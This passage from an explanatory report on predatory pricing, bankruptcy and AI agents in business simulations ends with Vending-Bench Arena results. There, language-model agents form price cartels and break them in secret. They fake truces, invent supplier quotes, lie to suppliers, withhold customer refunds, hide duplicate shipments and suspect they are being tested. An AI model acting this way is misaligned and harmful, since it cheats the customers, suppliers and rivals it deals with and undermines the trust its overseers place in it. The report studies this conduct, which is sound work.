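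At a cost of 0.51, A first set prices close to its cost and had pushed C out by the third round. A and B then raised their prices. Besanko and colleagues, who studied only two firms, had suggested that predation might be weaker with more firms, because the predator pays for the price war while every survivor benefits. B did benefit in this way, but the price war was still worthwhile for A.

Not every exit in these runs is the result of predation. If A's cost is 0.95 and every firm charges its best one-round price, A's demand falls below its cost after two rounds, so A is inefficient enough to fail without any firm trying to remove it. If A's cost is 0.51 and the firms price the same way, B and C survive all four rounds, so removing them requires a deliberately low price.

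### Could an agent have done better?

Pieroth and colleagues then checked whether the trained agents were close to a Nash equilibrium. They held two firms' strategies fixed, divided the third firm's possible prices into 32 steps, and searched for its most profitable plan. The search grows so quickly with the number of rounds that they could not run it for more than four.

No firm in any run could have gained more than 0.032 over the whole game. When A's cost was below 0.685, A missed at most 5% of the profit it could have earned. The Q-learning agents in the earlier audit did much worse on a similar test.

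The check is less reassuring for the victims, B and C. When A's cost was low, they could have earned up to 0.010 more, and in some cases they earned only about half of what was possible. Pieroth and colleagues set these relative figures aside because tiny differences look large when profits are so close to zero. That is arithmetically reasonable, but 0.010 is also the most that a firm with a cost of 0.80 can earn in the first round, so the difference matters to a firm trying to survive.

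The check also doesn't show how the agents would behave towards agents they didn't train with. Each agent's strategy is close to the best reply to the two agents it trained with, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the high prices of Q-learning pairs largely collapsed when the agents changed partners. Predation may be less sensitive to a change of rivals, since A's advantage comes from its costs and not from behaviour the agents learned together, but nobody has tested this.

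### Measuring sacrifice and recoupment

A low price is not enough to show predation in this market, because firms also cut prices to win customers for later rounds. Pieroth and colleagues therefore compared each firm's profit with what it would earn in equilibrium if nobody could leave. They define a firm's predatory incentive as

PI = − Σ(*t* < τ) max(0, *r**ₜ − *r*ₜ) + Σ(*t* ≥ τ) max(0, *r*ₜ − *r**ₜ)

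Here τ is the time of the first rival's exit, *r*ₜ is the firm's actual profit in round *t*, and *r**ₜ is its profit without exit. The first sum is the sacrifice and the second is the recoupment. If no rival leaves, the incentive is zero.

The paper's equations for a market without exit, in the version where firms see only the round number, allow this comparison at a cost of 0.51. With prices held at or above cost, A charges 0.51, 0.64, 0.80 and 0.95 in the four rounds. The next table compares A's profits in that market with its profits in the example above, where B and C left after the second round.

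| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's profit if nobody can leave | 0 | 0.078 | 0.169 | 0.191 |
| A's profit in the example with exit | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| What the measure counts | 0 | −0.059 | +0.249 | +0.227 |

A's predatory incentive is 0.417 in the example. It would be lower for trained agents, because B and C put up little resistance here.

The first row shows that competition is fierce even when firms cannot leave. A starts by selling at cost to win customers, and would start at 0.46, making a loss, if the rules allowed it. Because A already starts at cost here, the measure cannot record any sacrifice in the first round, however low A's price is. By the last round, the rivals' demand has fallen to 0.81, barely above the exit point, so A would need to do little more to remove them. A price below cost is not proof of predation, since A would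 choose one here even though it could never drive anyone out.

The measure also ignores any extra profit before the exit and any shortfall after it. A firm that gave up 5 before the exit, then gained 6 in one round and lost 4 in another, would have an incentive of +1 despite ending up 3 worse off. A positive value doesn't identify the predator either. When A drove out C, B's incentive was positive too, because B survived and took over some of C's customers. Finally, the comparison changes every firm's behaviour at once. A may earn less before the exit partly because B and C are competing harder to stay in the market, which is different from A choosing to give up profit. Besanko and colleagues avoided this problem by isolating the motives behind one firm's price, but their method requires solving the market completely.

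### Why seeing demand made no difference

In half the runs, every agent saw all three firms' demand before choosing a price. In the other half, each agent saw only the round number, so its strategy was a list of four prices. The four outcomes appeared in both settings, with very similar effects on welfare. Pieroth and colleagues conclude that predation depends more on timing than on detailed knowledge of demand.

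Part of the reason is that the market is predictable. Every game starts with the same demand, which never changes at random, and each agent has played the same two opponents in millions of games. Once the opponents' prices have settled, an agent that knows which round it is can in effect predict everyone's demand. Seeing that demand adds information only if someone does something unexpected. In a real market, where sales fall for many reasons, a predator that couldn't see its rival's condition might stop too early or continue long after the rival was safe.

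The result shows a difference between predatory pricing and tacit collusion. A seller must detect price cuts before it can punish them, but a predator can follow a schedule it fixed in advance.

### When buyers gained

Pieroth and colleagues also found that total welfare, meaning the firms' profits plus the buyers' surplus, was sometimes higher when firms left than in the market without exit. Buyers gained most when A's cost advantage was just large enough to force a rival out, because A then had to cut its price hard and had little time to profit afterwards. As A's advantage grew, the price war cost A less and the period of high prices lasted longer, so buyers gained less. Exit also moved production away from the firms with the highest costs.

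In the first round of the earlier example, cutting the price from 0.755 to 0.55 lowers A's profit by 0.042. Its buyers gain 0.071 if their surplus is measured as the usual triangle under the demand curve, (*D* − *p*)²/2. Total welfare rises because more people buy. The paper measures buyers' surplus as (*D* − *p*)², as if every buyer valued the good as highly as the keenest one, which doubles the weight of buyers in total welfare. This affects the size of the welfare changes but not the main finding. Where profits also rose, any gain in total welfare remains a gain when the buyers' part is halved.

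The rule for sharing out a failed firm's customers causes a more serious problem. Suppose A has a demand of 1.20 and a rival leaves with a demand of 0.79. None of the rival's customers would have paid it more than 0.79. The rule keeps the total area under the demand curves the same, so A's demand becomes √(1.20² + 0.79²), or 1.44. A's best price then rises from 0.86 to 0.97, yet the buyers' surplus also rises, from 0.060 to 0.107. In effect, the rule makes the rival's customers willing to pay more once they move to A. The market without exit has no such step, so some of the measured welfare gain and some of A's recoupment come from this rule. Without a rerun under a different rule, it's unclear how much of the gain would remain.

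With only four rounds, the winner also has little time to charge high prices. The learning-by-doing market of Besanko and colleagues never ends, and buyers' surplus per period there is eventually 64% lower in the equilibrium with the price war than in the peaceful one. Discounted over all periods, however, it is only about 4% lower, because the first buyers get very low prices. In a later study of similar markets, *How Efficient Is Dynamic Competition?*, Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2019) found that such price wars waste little of the possible surplus overall. Both sets of results are evidence that a price war can make up for much of what buyers lose later, but the buyers who face the later high prices are often not the ones who got the low prices.

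### How much of McGee's case survives

The agents in this market never sold at a loss, so this is predation only in the wider, economic sense. McGee would probably not have called it predation. His argument assumed equal costs, and he thought that a large enough cost advantage made the case one of natural monopoly. When the agents' costs were close together, none left the market, which fits his view.

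The ban on selling below cost also protects the predator. B and C cannot match a price of 0.55 for even one round, whereas a real firm with savings could match it for a while. Without the ban, A could also cut its price further, so it's hard to say whether predation would become more or less common.

The rules exclude McGee's other objections. A firm that leaves cannot reopen when prices recover, nobody can buy its plant, and no new firm can enter. A cannot offer to buy B or C. These rules make recoupment safer than it would be in most real markets. But the short horizon makes it harder, because A has at most three rounds to earn back the profit it gave up. In a longer game, predation might be worthwhile with a smaller cost advantage.

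The experiment is therefore better evidence about which strategies are profitable in this market than about what pricing software would do in a real one. No real firm could practise driving out its competitors 20 million times using their exact costs. Tran and Yu's language-model agents, which had far less practice, never discovered a price war that would have been profitable. People also depart from the equilibrium in this kind of market. In *Some Results of Experimental Duopoly Markets with Demand Inertia* (Keser, 1993), an experiment with two sellers and buyers who were slow to switch between them, players did so and charged higher prices the second time they played.

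A firm's cash reserves do not affect whether it stays in the market. It leaves when its demand drops below its unit cost, even if it has made a profit in every round, and it pays no rent or wages before then. Telser's question of how long a victim's reserves would last therefore does not arise.

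## Bankruptcy: how capital and costs decide who survives

Firms also fail when no rival is trying to remove them. A firm may run out of money after a string of bad months, lose its credit, or order stock that it cannot sell. A rival's ruin is accidental if the surviving firm would have charged the same prices even if the rival could never close, and predatory if the survivor gave up profit only because the rival might close. The agents in the previous section's market were predatory in this sense, and cash played no part in their rivals' ruin. Cash matters a great deal in most other bankruptcies.

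### Gambler's ruin

Two players start with 10 and 90 units of money. In each round they toss a fair coin, and the loser pays the winner one unit, until one of them has nothing left. The player with 10 goes broke 90% of the time. The problem is known as gambler's ruin, and Blaise Pascal sent an early version of it to Pierre de Fermat in 1656.

To derive the result, let *w*(*n*) be the chance that a player who now holds *n* units ends up with all 100. The player wins each round with probability *p* and loses it with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, so

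*w*(*n*) = *p* × *w*(*n* + 1) + *q* × *w*(*n* − 1)

Rearranging this gives

*w*(*n* + 1) − *w*(*n*) = (*q*/*p*) × [*w*(*n*) − *w*(*n* − 1)]

Each extra unit of money therefore adds *q*/*p* times as much to the chance of winning as the unit before it. A player with nothing has no chance, and a player with 100 has already won. With a fair coin, *q*/*p* is 1, so all 100 units add the same amount, 1%, and a player with 10 units wins 10% of the time. With any other coin, write *r* for *q*/*p* and add up the steps:

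*w*(*n*) = (1 − *rⁿ*) ÷ (1 − *r*¹⁰⁰)

Suppose the poorer player is slightly better and wins 51% of rounds. Then *r* is about 0.961, *r*¹⁰ is 0.670 and *r*¹⁰⁰ is 0.018. The poorer player's chance of bankrupting the richer one is 0.330/0.982, or 34%, so it still goes broke 66% of the time. The table gives the chance of going broke for other cases.

| Share of rounds won | Starts with 10 of 100 | Starts with 50 | Starts with 90 |
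|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 99% | 88% | 34% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 51% | 66% | 12% | 1% |
| 55% | 13% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If the share of rounds won is a rough proxy for how low a firm's costs are, a small cost advantage helps a firm far more when it has enough capital to wait for the advantage to take effect. Raising the share of rounds won from 49% to 51% cuts the risk of ruin from 88% to 12% for a player with half the money, but only from 99% to 66% for a player with a tenth of it.

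The richer player gains 10 units nine times out of ten and loses 90 the other time, so on average it doesn't profit from the fair game. But in a market, the survivor also gets rid of a competitor. In the first section's example, a seller that had been earning 25 a round earned 100 once it was alone, so a rival's accidental bankruptcy can be worth as much to the survivor as a successful price war.

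Real firms have more choices than these players, such as varying the stakes. In a fair game played until someone is broke, the size of the stakes doesn't change the odds, but a player with an edge does better with small ones. The player who wins 51% of rounds goes broke 45% of the time if the stake is half a unit and 88% of the time if it is ten units. The richer player, who lacks the edge, therefore has a reason to raise the stakes. It loses 24 of its 90 units on average with stakes of one, but only 2 with stakes of ten. Against an opponent who could never go broke, raising the stakes would just make the richer player lose faster. A firm can deliberately ruin a poorer rival in the same way, through a price war that increases both firms' monthly losses. A cautious gambler could stake a fixed fraction of whatever money is left and never quite reach zero, but a shop can't reduce its rent after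 a bad month.

Since markets are seldom strictly zero-sum, both firms may do well in a growing market or fail in a price war. A firm can also go broke without a rival. If it gains one unit in 51% of months and loses one in the rest, the chance that it ever runs out of money is *rⁿ*, or 67% with 10 units in reserve. That is almost the same as against the opponent with 90 units. With 50 units in reserve, the chance falls to 14%.

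### When the lender stops lending

Lenders tend to pull back when a firm is losing money, which is when it most needs them. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990) argue in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* that this caution makes sense for lenders but gives rivals a motive to cause the losses.

In an example with invented numbers, a firm needs a loan of 30 at the start of each of two years. It earns 140 in a good year and 20 in a bad one, with equal chances, so it is well worth funding. But the bank cannot see whether a year was good or bad. The owner could always report a bad year and hand over only 20, so a bank that lent regardless would lose 10 each time. The bank therefore refuses a second loan after a reported bad year. An owner who has had a good first year expects to keep 60 from the second, and so will pay up to 80 to get the second loan: the 20 due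 after a reported bad year plus that 60. With this threat in place, the bank expects to make 15 over the two years.

Now suppose a rival can spend 10 on a price cut that raises the chance of a bad first year from 50% to 80%, and would earn an extra 50 in the second year if the firm closed. The price cut adds 0.3 × 50, or 15, to the rival's expected second-year earnings, which is more than the 10 it costs, so the rival cuts its price. The bank's expected profit drops to zero.

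If the bank promised the second loan whatever happened, the rival would gain nothing from cutting its price, but the owner would never admit to a good year. According to Bolton and Scharfstein, the best contract balances these two problems. In the example, the bank could grant the second loan after 40% of bad years. The price cut would then be worth only 9 to the rival, less than it costs. The owner would now pay at most 56 after a good year, but the bank would still make a profit of 1.

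The banks in the previous section mistake a victim of predation for a badly run firm, but predation can work without that mistake. In a 1988 draft, *Agency Problems, Financial Contracting, and Predation*, Bolton and Scharfstein stress that everyone in their model knows the firm is a sound investment. The predator exploits the lending rule rather than anyone's beliefs about costs or demand. That rule may leave a sound firm unable to get the reserves it needs, which helps to answer Telser's point that a victim with enough reserves has nothing to fear.

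Lenders can also ruin a sound firm by accident. If several have lent to it, each may refuse to renew its loan only because it expects the others to refuse, and the firm fails although it could eventually have repaid them all. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) puts language-model agents in this position, as well as in bank runs and crowdfunding campaigns, and compares ways for them to commit in advance. How well the commitments worked depended on the situation.

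### Learning firms among simpler ones

Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, placed Q-learning agents in a simulated economy with wages, loans and bankruptcies. It has 1,000 workers, one bank, 20 makers of machinery and 100 firms that sell consumer goods. In each period, these 100 firms choose a price and an amount to produce, and anything they don't sell is lost. Most follow a fixed rule:

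| | Price below the average | Price at or above the average |
|---|---|---|
| Sold everything | Raise the price | Produce more |
| Goods left over | Produce less | Cut the price |

Brusatin and colleagues replaced between 1 and 20 of these firms with Q-learners. Each learner receives roughly the same information as the simpler firms, namely how its price compares with the average and how its output compares with demand. Its reward is its profit, or −100 in a period when it is bankrupt. The learners trained over 100 simulations of 5,000 periods each, with a discount factor of 0.95.

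Competition is stronger when each consumer visits more firms, because undercutting then wins more customers. The number of firms visited ranged from 2 to 10. Consumers pick these firms at random, buy from the cheapest first, and go on to the next if they have money left. The cheapest of the 100 firms is therefore the first choice of everyone who visits it, which is 2% of consumers if each visits two firms and 5% if each visits five. The average firm is the first choice of 1%.

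When consumers visited only two firms, a single learner produced very little and charged extremely high prices, a strategy that Brusatin and colleagues call market power. It could still find buyers because many consumers had no other shop where they could spend the rest of their money. When consumers visited around three firms, the learner switched abruptly to what the researchers call dumping, keeping its price just below its competitors' and selling large quantities.

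Dumping works less well when many firms do it. When each consumer made five visits and all the learners shared one Q-table, the learners dumped if there were only one or two of them. With three or more, they charged about the market price, produced moderate amounts and made much lower profits. Brusatin and colleagues call this third strategy perfect competition, though they admit that this stretches the term. They did not calculate a competitive price, and at least 80 of the 100 firms behind the average price were following the fixed rule. So although the learners had stopped undercutting the market, it is not known how far above the competitive price the market was.

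Learners with separate tables earned more in total because they could specialise. With three learners, all could keep dumping. With four or more, some dumped while others followed the market, and with 15 or more, a few charged very high prices. A shared table prevents specialisation because it gives every learner the same action in the same situation. Brusatin and colleagues see "subtle tacit coordination" among the three dumpers. But they did not force any learner to change its price to see how the others responded, so there is no evidence that the learners punished one another, and they could have found separate niches without doing so.

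The simpler firms consistently earned less than the learners. When a learner was dumping, a simpler firm's sales sometimes fell to zero for several periods, which Brusatin and colleagues interpret as a sudden bankruptcy followed by a slow recovery. This is plausible under the fixed rule, because a firm that loses customers to a cheaper rival has already paid its workers for goods it now has to throw away, and it can respond only by cutting its price or its output, but not both at once. The evidence doesn't show how many firms the learners ruined, because it consists of a sample firm's sales over time, not a count of bankruptcies with and without learners.

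The bankruptcies were probably unintended, although Brusatin and colleagues describe dumping as cutting prices "to eliminate competition". The learner priced only slightly below its competitors and earned high profits from the extra sales, so there was no sign that it sacrificed profit it would later need to recoup. Failed firms also came back, and with 100 sellers in the market, the closure of one would free up only about 1% of sales. Rerunning the simulation with simpler firms that cannot go bankrupt would settle the question. If the learner still dumped, the original bankruptcies were a side effect.

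Total output was higher with any number of learners than with none. Dumping made output less stable than in the original economy, which Brusatin and colleagues attribute to bankruptcies among simpler firms. When three or more learners used a shared table, output was more stable than in the original economy.

### Ordering too much

Firms in a supply chain buy from one another rather than compete, but they can still bankrupt each other by ordering badly. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from ETH Zurich for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, began with a simulated supply chain of businesses run by language models. Bankruptcies "happened a lot" because of ordinary coordination failures. The researchers used the models available when they submitted the paper, then repeated the experiments in December 2026 with 16 newer ones, including two modified to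 stop refusing harmful requests. In later phases, they studied what agents do to win back their losses, including harmful transactions. How often firms fail in any such simulation depends heavily on the starting cash and running costs its designers choose, so the result is better evidence that agents can fail this way than of how often they would in practice.

A well-known weakness of supply chains could produce such failures. Small swings in what customers buy turn into large swings in orders further up the chain. *MANGO Arena* (2026), another test in which a language model runs each company, calls this by its usual name, the bullwhip effect. People reliably produce it in the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which each player runs one stage of a supply chain.

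One cause is forgetting about goods that are already on their way. Suppose a shop sells 10 units a week, wants 20 in stock, and waits three weeks for a delivery. One week it sells 20, so its stock falls to 10. It orders the usual 10 plus 10 to refill the shelf. The next week the shelf is still half empty, because nothing extra has arrived, so the shop orders 20 again, and then again the week after. When the deliveries come, it has 40 units and stops ordering. From the week of the surge, its supplier receives these orders:

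20, 20, 20, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 20, 30

By the end, the shop's shelf is empty. A shop that counted the goods already on their way would have ordered 20 once and then gone back to 10.

If the supplier makes 1 on each unit and pays 8 a week in wages, it normally clears 2 a week. It earns 30 more than usual in the first three weeks, then loses 32 in the four weeks without orders. It survives if it saved the extra money. But if it mistook the first three weeks for lasting growth and spent the money on expanding, it may fail, which would benefit nobody, least of all the shop.

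*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) reviews research suggesting that language models, like people, don't fully count what they have already ordered. Their orders also vary widely between runs of the same game. Letting the agents negotiate with one another can reduce the swings. Other researchers capped the agents' budgets to stop them from over-ordering in a panic.

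A café in Stockholm had a similar problem with real money. In April 2026, Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, put an agent running on Google's Gemini in charge of it with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within about a month the agent had used up more than $16,000 and taken only $5,700 in sales. It had bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no menu item used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed these purchases to the model's limited memory, saying that it "completely forgets" an old order once the order drops out of its context window. Some of the money went on setting up the café, so the first month's figures may make the business look worse than it was.

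In a similar test of newer models, every business lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon start five businesses each in late November 2026, with $1,000 per business. Astra did best, with an average loss of $89, by spending little on advertising and selling nothing. Three days is too short to judge a new business, and an $89 loss is far from bankruptcy, but if losses continued at that rate, the money would run out in about five weeks.

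## Vending-Bench Arena: a simulated year of competing shops

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which language models, unlike the agent in the Stockholm café, compete with AI rivals. They operate vending machines for a simulated year and can bargain, fix prices, lie or go bankrupt. In six games from July 2026, the agents repeatedly made price agreements and broke them. In September, three newer models competed without making any price agreements, but all three lied to their suppliers.

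### One machine, $500 and a year

The basic rules come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model runs a vending machine alone. An agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches the internet for wholesalers, haggles with them by email, moves delivered goods from storage into the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or go back on their offers, deliveries can be late, and even a trusted supplier may close. Unhappy customers write to demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

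An agent that fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row is eliminated, so it can go bankrupt, unlike the sellers in most pricing experiments. But the starting money covers the fee for 250 days, so an agent that did nothing would last until about day 261. To go broke sooner, it would have to lose money on something else, most likely stock.

In the arena, all the vending machines stand at the same location, and the agents can email, trade with and pay one another. Each agent's score is its own final bank balance. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology digest, the agents in the July games knew that their competitors were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. They could report one another to a management address, but management never intervened. Every report received an automatic reply that it "may or may not be acted upon", according to TechRepublic's *Claude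 Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Sellers who agreed on prices therefore had to enforce the agreement themselves.

### A floor of $2.15

The July games were between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechFeed describes one exchange in which Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks that cost $1.50 for less than $2.15, then immediately priced its own at $2.14.

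Simple arithmetic explains the price cut. Suppose the three sellers split the customers equally when their prices are equal, and otherwise every buyer goes to the cheapest machine.

| Prices | Profit per drink | Sol's share of customers | Sol's profit per potential customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | $0.65 | one third | $0.22 |
| Sol charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $0.64 | all | $0.64 |
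| All three charge $2.14 | $0.64 | one third | $0.21 |

Sol almost triples its profit by charging one cent less per drink. In reality, few people would change machines to save a cent, but Sol profits from the cut once its share of customers rises from 33.3% to 33.9%, which means attracting fewer than one in a hundred of its rivals' customers.

Matching the cut would hardly punish Sol. With all three at $2.14, Sol would earn a third of a cent less per potential customer than at $2.15, so the others would have to match the cut for 127 days to cancel what Sol gained from one day of undercutting. If they dropped their prices to cost, they would cancel it in two days. By the repeated-game condition in the first section, three patient sellers could keep to the price floor, but only if each expected a cut to bring that kind of response.

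Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and lowered its own prices, but did not report Sol to management. Sol, which had started the price cuts, then asked management to punish Opus 5, but the complaint had no effect.

Sol may have made the offer sincerely and then been tempted to undercut it, or it may have wanted its rivals to commit to a price that it could undercut. Its price fits both explanations. A seller that knows its rivals will charge exactly $2.15 can take their customers with the smallest possible price cut, so proposing a price agreement is useful even to an agent that doesn't intend to keep it.

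### Broken truces and a wholesale business

Opus 5 turned down another proposal for a price floor because it might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. It then suggested that each agent sell different products. According to *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir, amenazar* (Miranda, 2026), Opus 5 reasoned that a split by product would involve no anticompetitive agreement. But an explicit agreement to divide a market is also a cartel, and the only machine that sells cola can charge the monopoly price for it. Jain and Kiran's Gemini agents also ended up selling one product each, but without an explicit agreement.

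Other agreements failed because Opus 5 broke them in secret. It promised Kimi K3 that one pact would last all year, broke it after 12 days, and admitted this only a week later. During that week, both of Kimi K3's rivals were undercutting its prices. In another game, Opus 5 sent an email with the subject "Let's stop the price war" (in Miranda's Spanish, "Paremos la guerra de precios") while planning in its own records to keep cutting prices on its most profitable products.

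An agent gains more from breaking a price agreement if it does so secretly. In the example above, Sol gains $0.42 per potential customer for each day that the others stay at $2.15. If they keep believing in the truce for a week, Sol collects that gain seven times instead of once. A false promise to stop a price war can therefore hurt rivals more than an open price cut.

Across the six games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. These counts aren't adjusted for how many agreements each agent made. Still, the 14 broken agreements suggest that the agents found it much easier to form cartels than to maintain them. In Anthropic's pricing game, too, agents with a private channel soon agreed on price floors.

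Opus 5 also found a way to pressure its rivals without changing its own prices. Without being told to become a wholesaler, it offered them stock at a bulk discount if they kept to the retail prices it wanted. According to Miranda, Sol refused and repeatedly reported Opus 5 to management. Withdrawing the discount would be a cheaper way to punish a rival than a price war, because the rival would pay more for every later order and the wholesaler would lose only its profit on those sales. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a similar plan from June 2026, in which Claude Fable 5 wanted to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies and then dictate the competitor's prices.

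### Final balances

Andon Labs also tests each model alone, which shows roughly how much money rivals cost it. The table combines those results with the balances from the July games and from four games in September, reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). All balances include each agent's starting $500.

| Games | Model | Final balance alone | Final balance in the arena |
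|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| July | Kimi K3 | – | about $3,200 |
| September | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| September | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

Some press reports mixed up the two tests. TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) give $11,182 as Opus 5's result against the other models, which would make it the winner. Opus 5 averaged that amount when it ran a machine alone, and it came second in the July arena.

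Rivals reduced every model's balance, by 12% for Opus 5.5 and by 37% for Opus 5. But the game was far from zero-sum, and the simulated location evidently has room for more than one profitable machine. The three September agents ended with about $26,550 between them, while the best solo result, by GPT-6 Astra, was $15,515.

There is no report of a rival going bankrupt in these games. Kimi K3 did worst, yet it finished with an average of more than six times its starting money, though an average over several games could hide a single bankruptcy. Opus 5's broken promises evidently reduced its rivals' sales without bankrupting them. Undercutting may not be the main reason for Kimi K3's low balance, since the model was also outside the top ten in the solo test.

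The cartels don't seem to have raised the agents' earnings much. In July, Sol and Opus 5 together earned 69% of their combined solo balances. In September, without any price agreements, the three agents earned 78% of theirs. The two groups of models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show how much collusion earned them, but agreements that rarely last are unlikely to increase profits much.

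Customers also lost money through unpaid refunds. Over the six July games, Opus 5 paid them $8.54 in refunds and Sol paid $655, according to TechRepublic. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money and effort by ignoring refund requests because there was no clear penalty. Sol finished first despite paying about $109 a game in refunds.

### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5

Andon Labs has tested several generations of Claude in the arena, and the amount of collusion has not moved in one direction.

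| Claude model, 2026 | Price agreements | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Recruited all three rivals into a cartel | Sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied it |
| Opus 4.8, May | Joined cartels, but less than earlier models | None found |
| Fable 5, June | The only model in its games to propose collusion | Invented a competing quote |
| Opus 5, July | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games | Invented quotes and hid broken agreements |
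| Opus 5.5, September | Considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it | Invented quotes and past prices |

Opus 4.6 set the pattern by forming a cartel and directing its rivals to expensive suppliers. The cartel raised the price of water to $3, Futurism reports. The second tactic, unlike predatory pricing, didn't require the agent to sacrifice profit. Rivals that pay more for each drink can't cut their prices as far, so the agent gains even if they all stay in business.

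Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls the next model in the table a step forward in alignment but a step back in performance. OpenAI's models show that an honest agent doesn't have to accept lower profits. GPT-6 Astra has the highest solo balance of any model, and Andon Labs never caught it lying.

The old behaviour returned with Fable 5, which was the only model to propose price collusion in games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. GPT-5.5 had, however, taken part in price cartels in earlier arena games against Opus 4.7.

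The clearest change is between Opus 5, which colluded in all six of its games, and Opus 5.5, which colluded in none of its four. If the two models were equally likely to collude, there would be a 1 in 210 chance that all four games without collusion were Opus 5.5's, so chance is a poor explanation. But four games are too few to show that Opus 5.5 never colludes. A model that colluded in half of its games would have about a 1 in 16 chance of not colluding in any of four.

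The thirty or so rejections are better evidence than the absence of a cartel in four games, since an agent may form no cartel only because the idea never comes up. Opus 5.5 considered forming one seven or eight times a game and decided against it each time, through the end of the simulated year. Miranda reports that Opus 5 also refused to collude at first, on ethical grounds, but later gave in.

Opus 5.5 may have had less inducement to collude, though, because its rivals in September, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, did not collude either. Opus 5 had played against GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed price floors itself. Running Opus 5.5 against Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would help to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its opponents.

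Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 when each ran a machine alone. Refusing to collude probably doesn't explain the difference, since a solo agent has no competitor to collude with. In the arena, Opus 5.5 finished with more than Opus 5 had, though against different rivals.

### No cartels, but invented prices

Opus 5.5 was less scrupulous with its suppliers. In one solo run, it multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged roughly those amounts for months, though it had used that distributor for about three weeks. In another, it failed to get its supplier to lower the $1.35 price of a soda, then told a competing supplier that its current one charged $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price, which was about a quarter less than Opus 5.5 had been paying.

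Language models often misremember figures, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol is the first GPT model Andon Labs has seen lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, and wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

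Opus 5.5 therefore seems less willing to collude, but the drop in collusion does not show that the newer models have become honest traders in general. A plausible reason for the drop is that price-fixing is a well-known offence under a statute that a model can name. Opus 5 had already brought up the Sherman Act before finding a way around it. Bluffing about a competing offer is common in human bargaining, so a model may not treat it as the same kind of offence. Unlike forming a cartel, lying to a supplier also requires no partner.

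The drop also doesn't show that buyers paid less. Andon Labs looks for collusion in the agents' emails, notes and reasoning. Tacit collusion would leave no emails and might not appear in the reasoning either. To find out whether prices stayed high in September anyway, as they often did in the experiments without communication, Andon Labs would need to compare them with the competitive price and test how the agents respond to a forced price cut. Final balances can't show this, because they also depend on how well an agent buys and how much stock it wastes.

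### How far to trust the games

The results vary a lot from run to run. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which introduced the solo test, found that every model had some runs that broke down because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop of irrelevant messages. The models have improved since, but Opus 5's solo average still has a margin of $2,094 either way. The July gap of about $400 between Sol and Opus 5 and the September gap of $164 between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 are small by comparison. GPT-6 Sol's lead is more convincing, since it won three of the four games and did best of the three models in the solo test.

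The instructions also push the agents towards profit. In the solo version, the prompt makes the final bank balance the only measure of success and has no instruction to behave as a responsible company would. TechRepublic describes the goal in the arena as making more money than the other models. If the agents understood it that way, it would help to explain the broken truces. Only one agent can finish first, so a cartel that raises everyone's balance equally doesn't help any of them win. An agent can get ahead by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. Real firms care more about their own profit than their rank, so they would have less reason to cheat.

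Management's silence also matters, because Opus 5 ignored refund requests after noticing that nothing happened to agents that did, and it might have behaved differently if a complaint had ever led to a fine. The arena is therefore a reasonable model of a market without oversight, but a poor model of a company with a working compliance department. A later section describes experiments in which enforcement does change agents' behavior.

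Some agents also know or suspect that they are in a simulation. Opus 4.6 knew, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). An agent that thinks it is playing a game may bluff and cheat more freely than it would with real customers. According to TechFeed, this doesn't reassure Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs. He argues that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that a model can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business.

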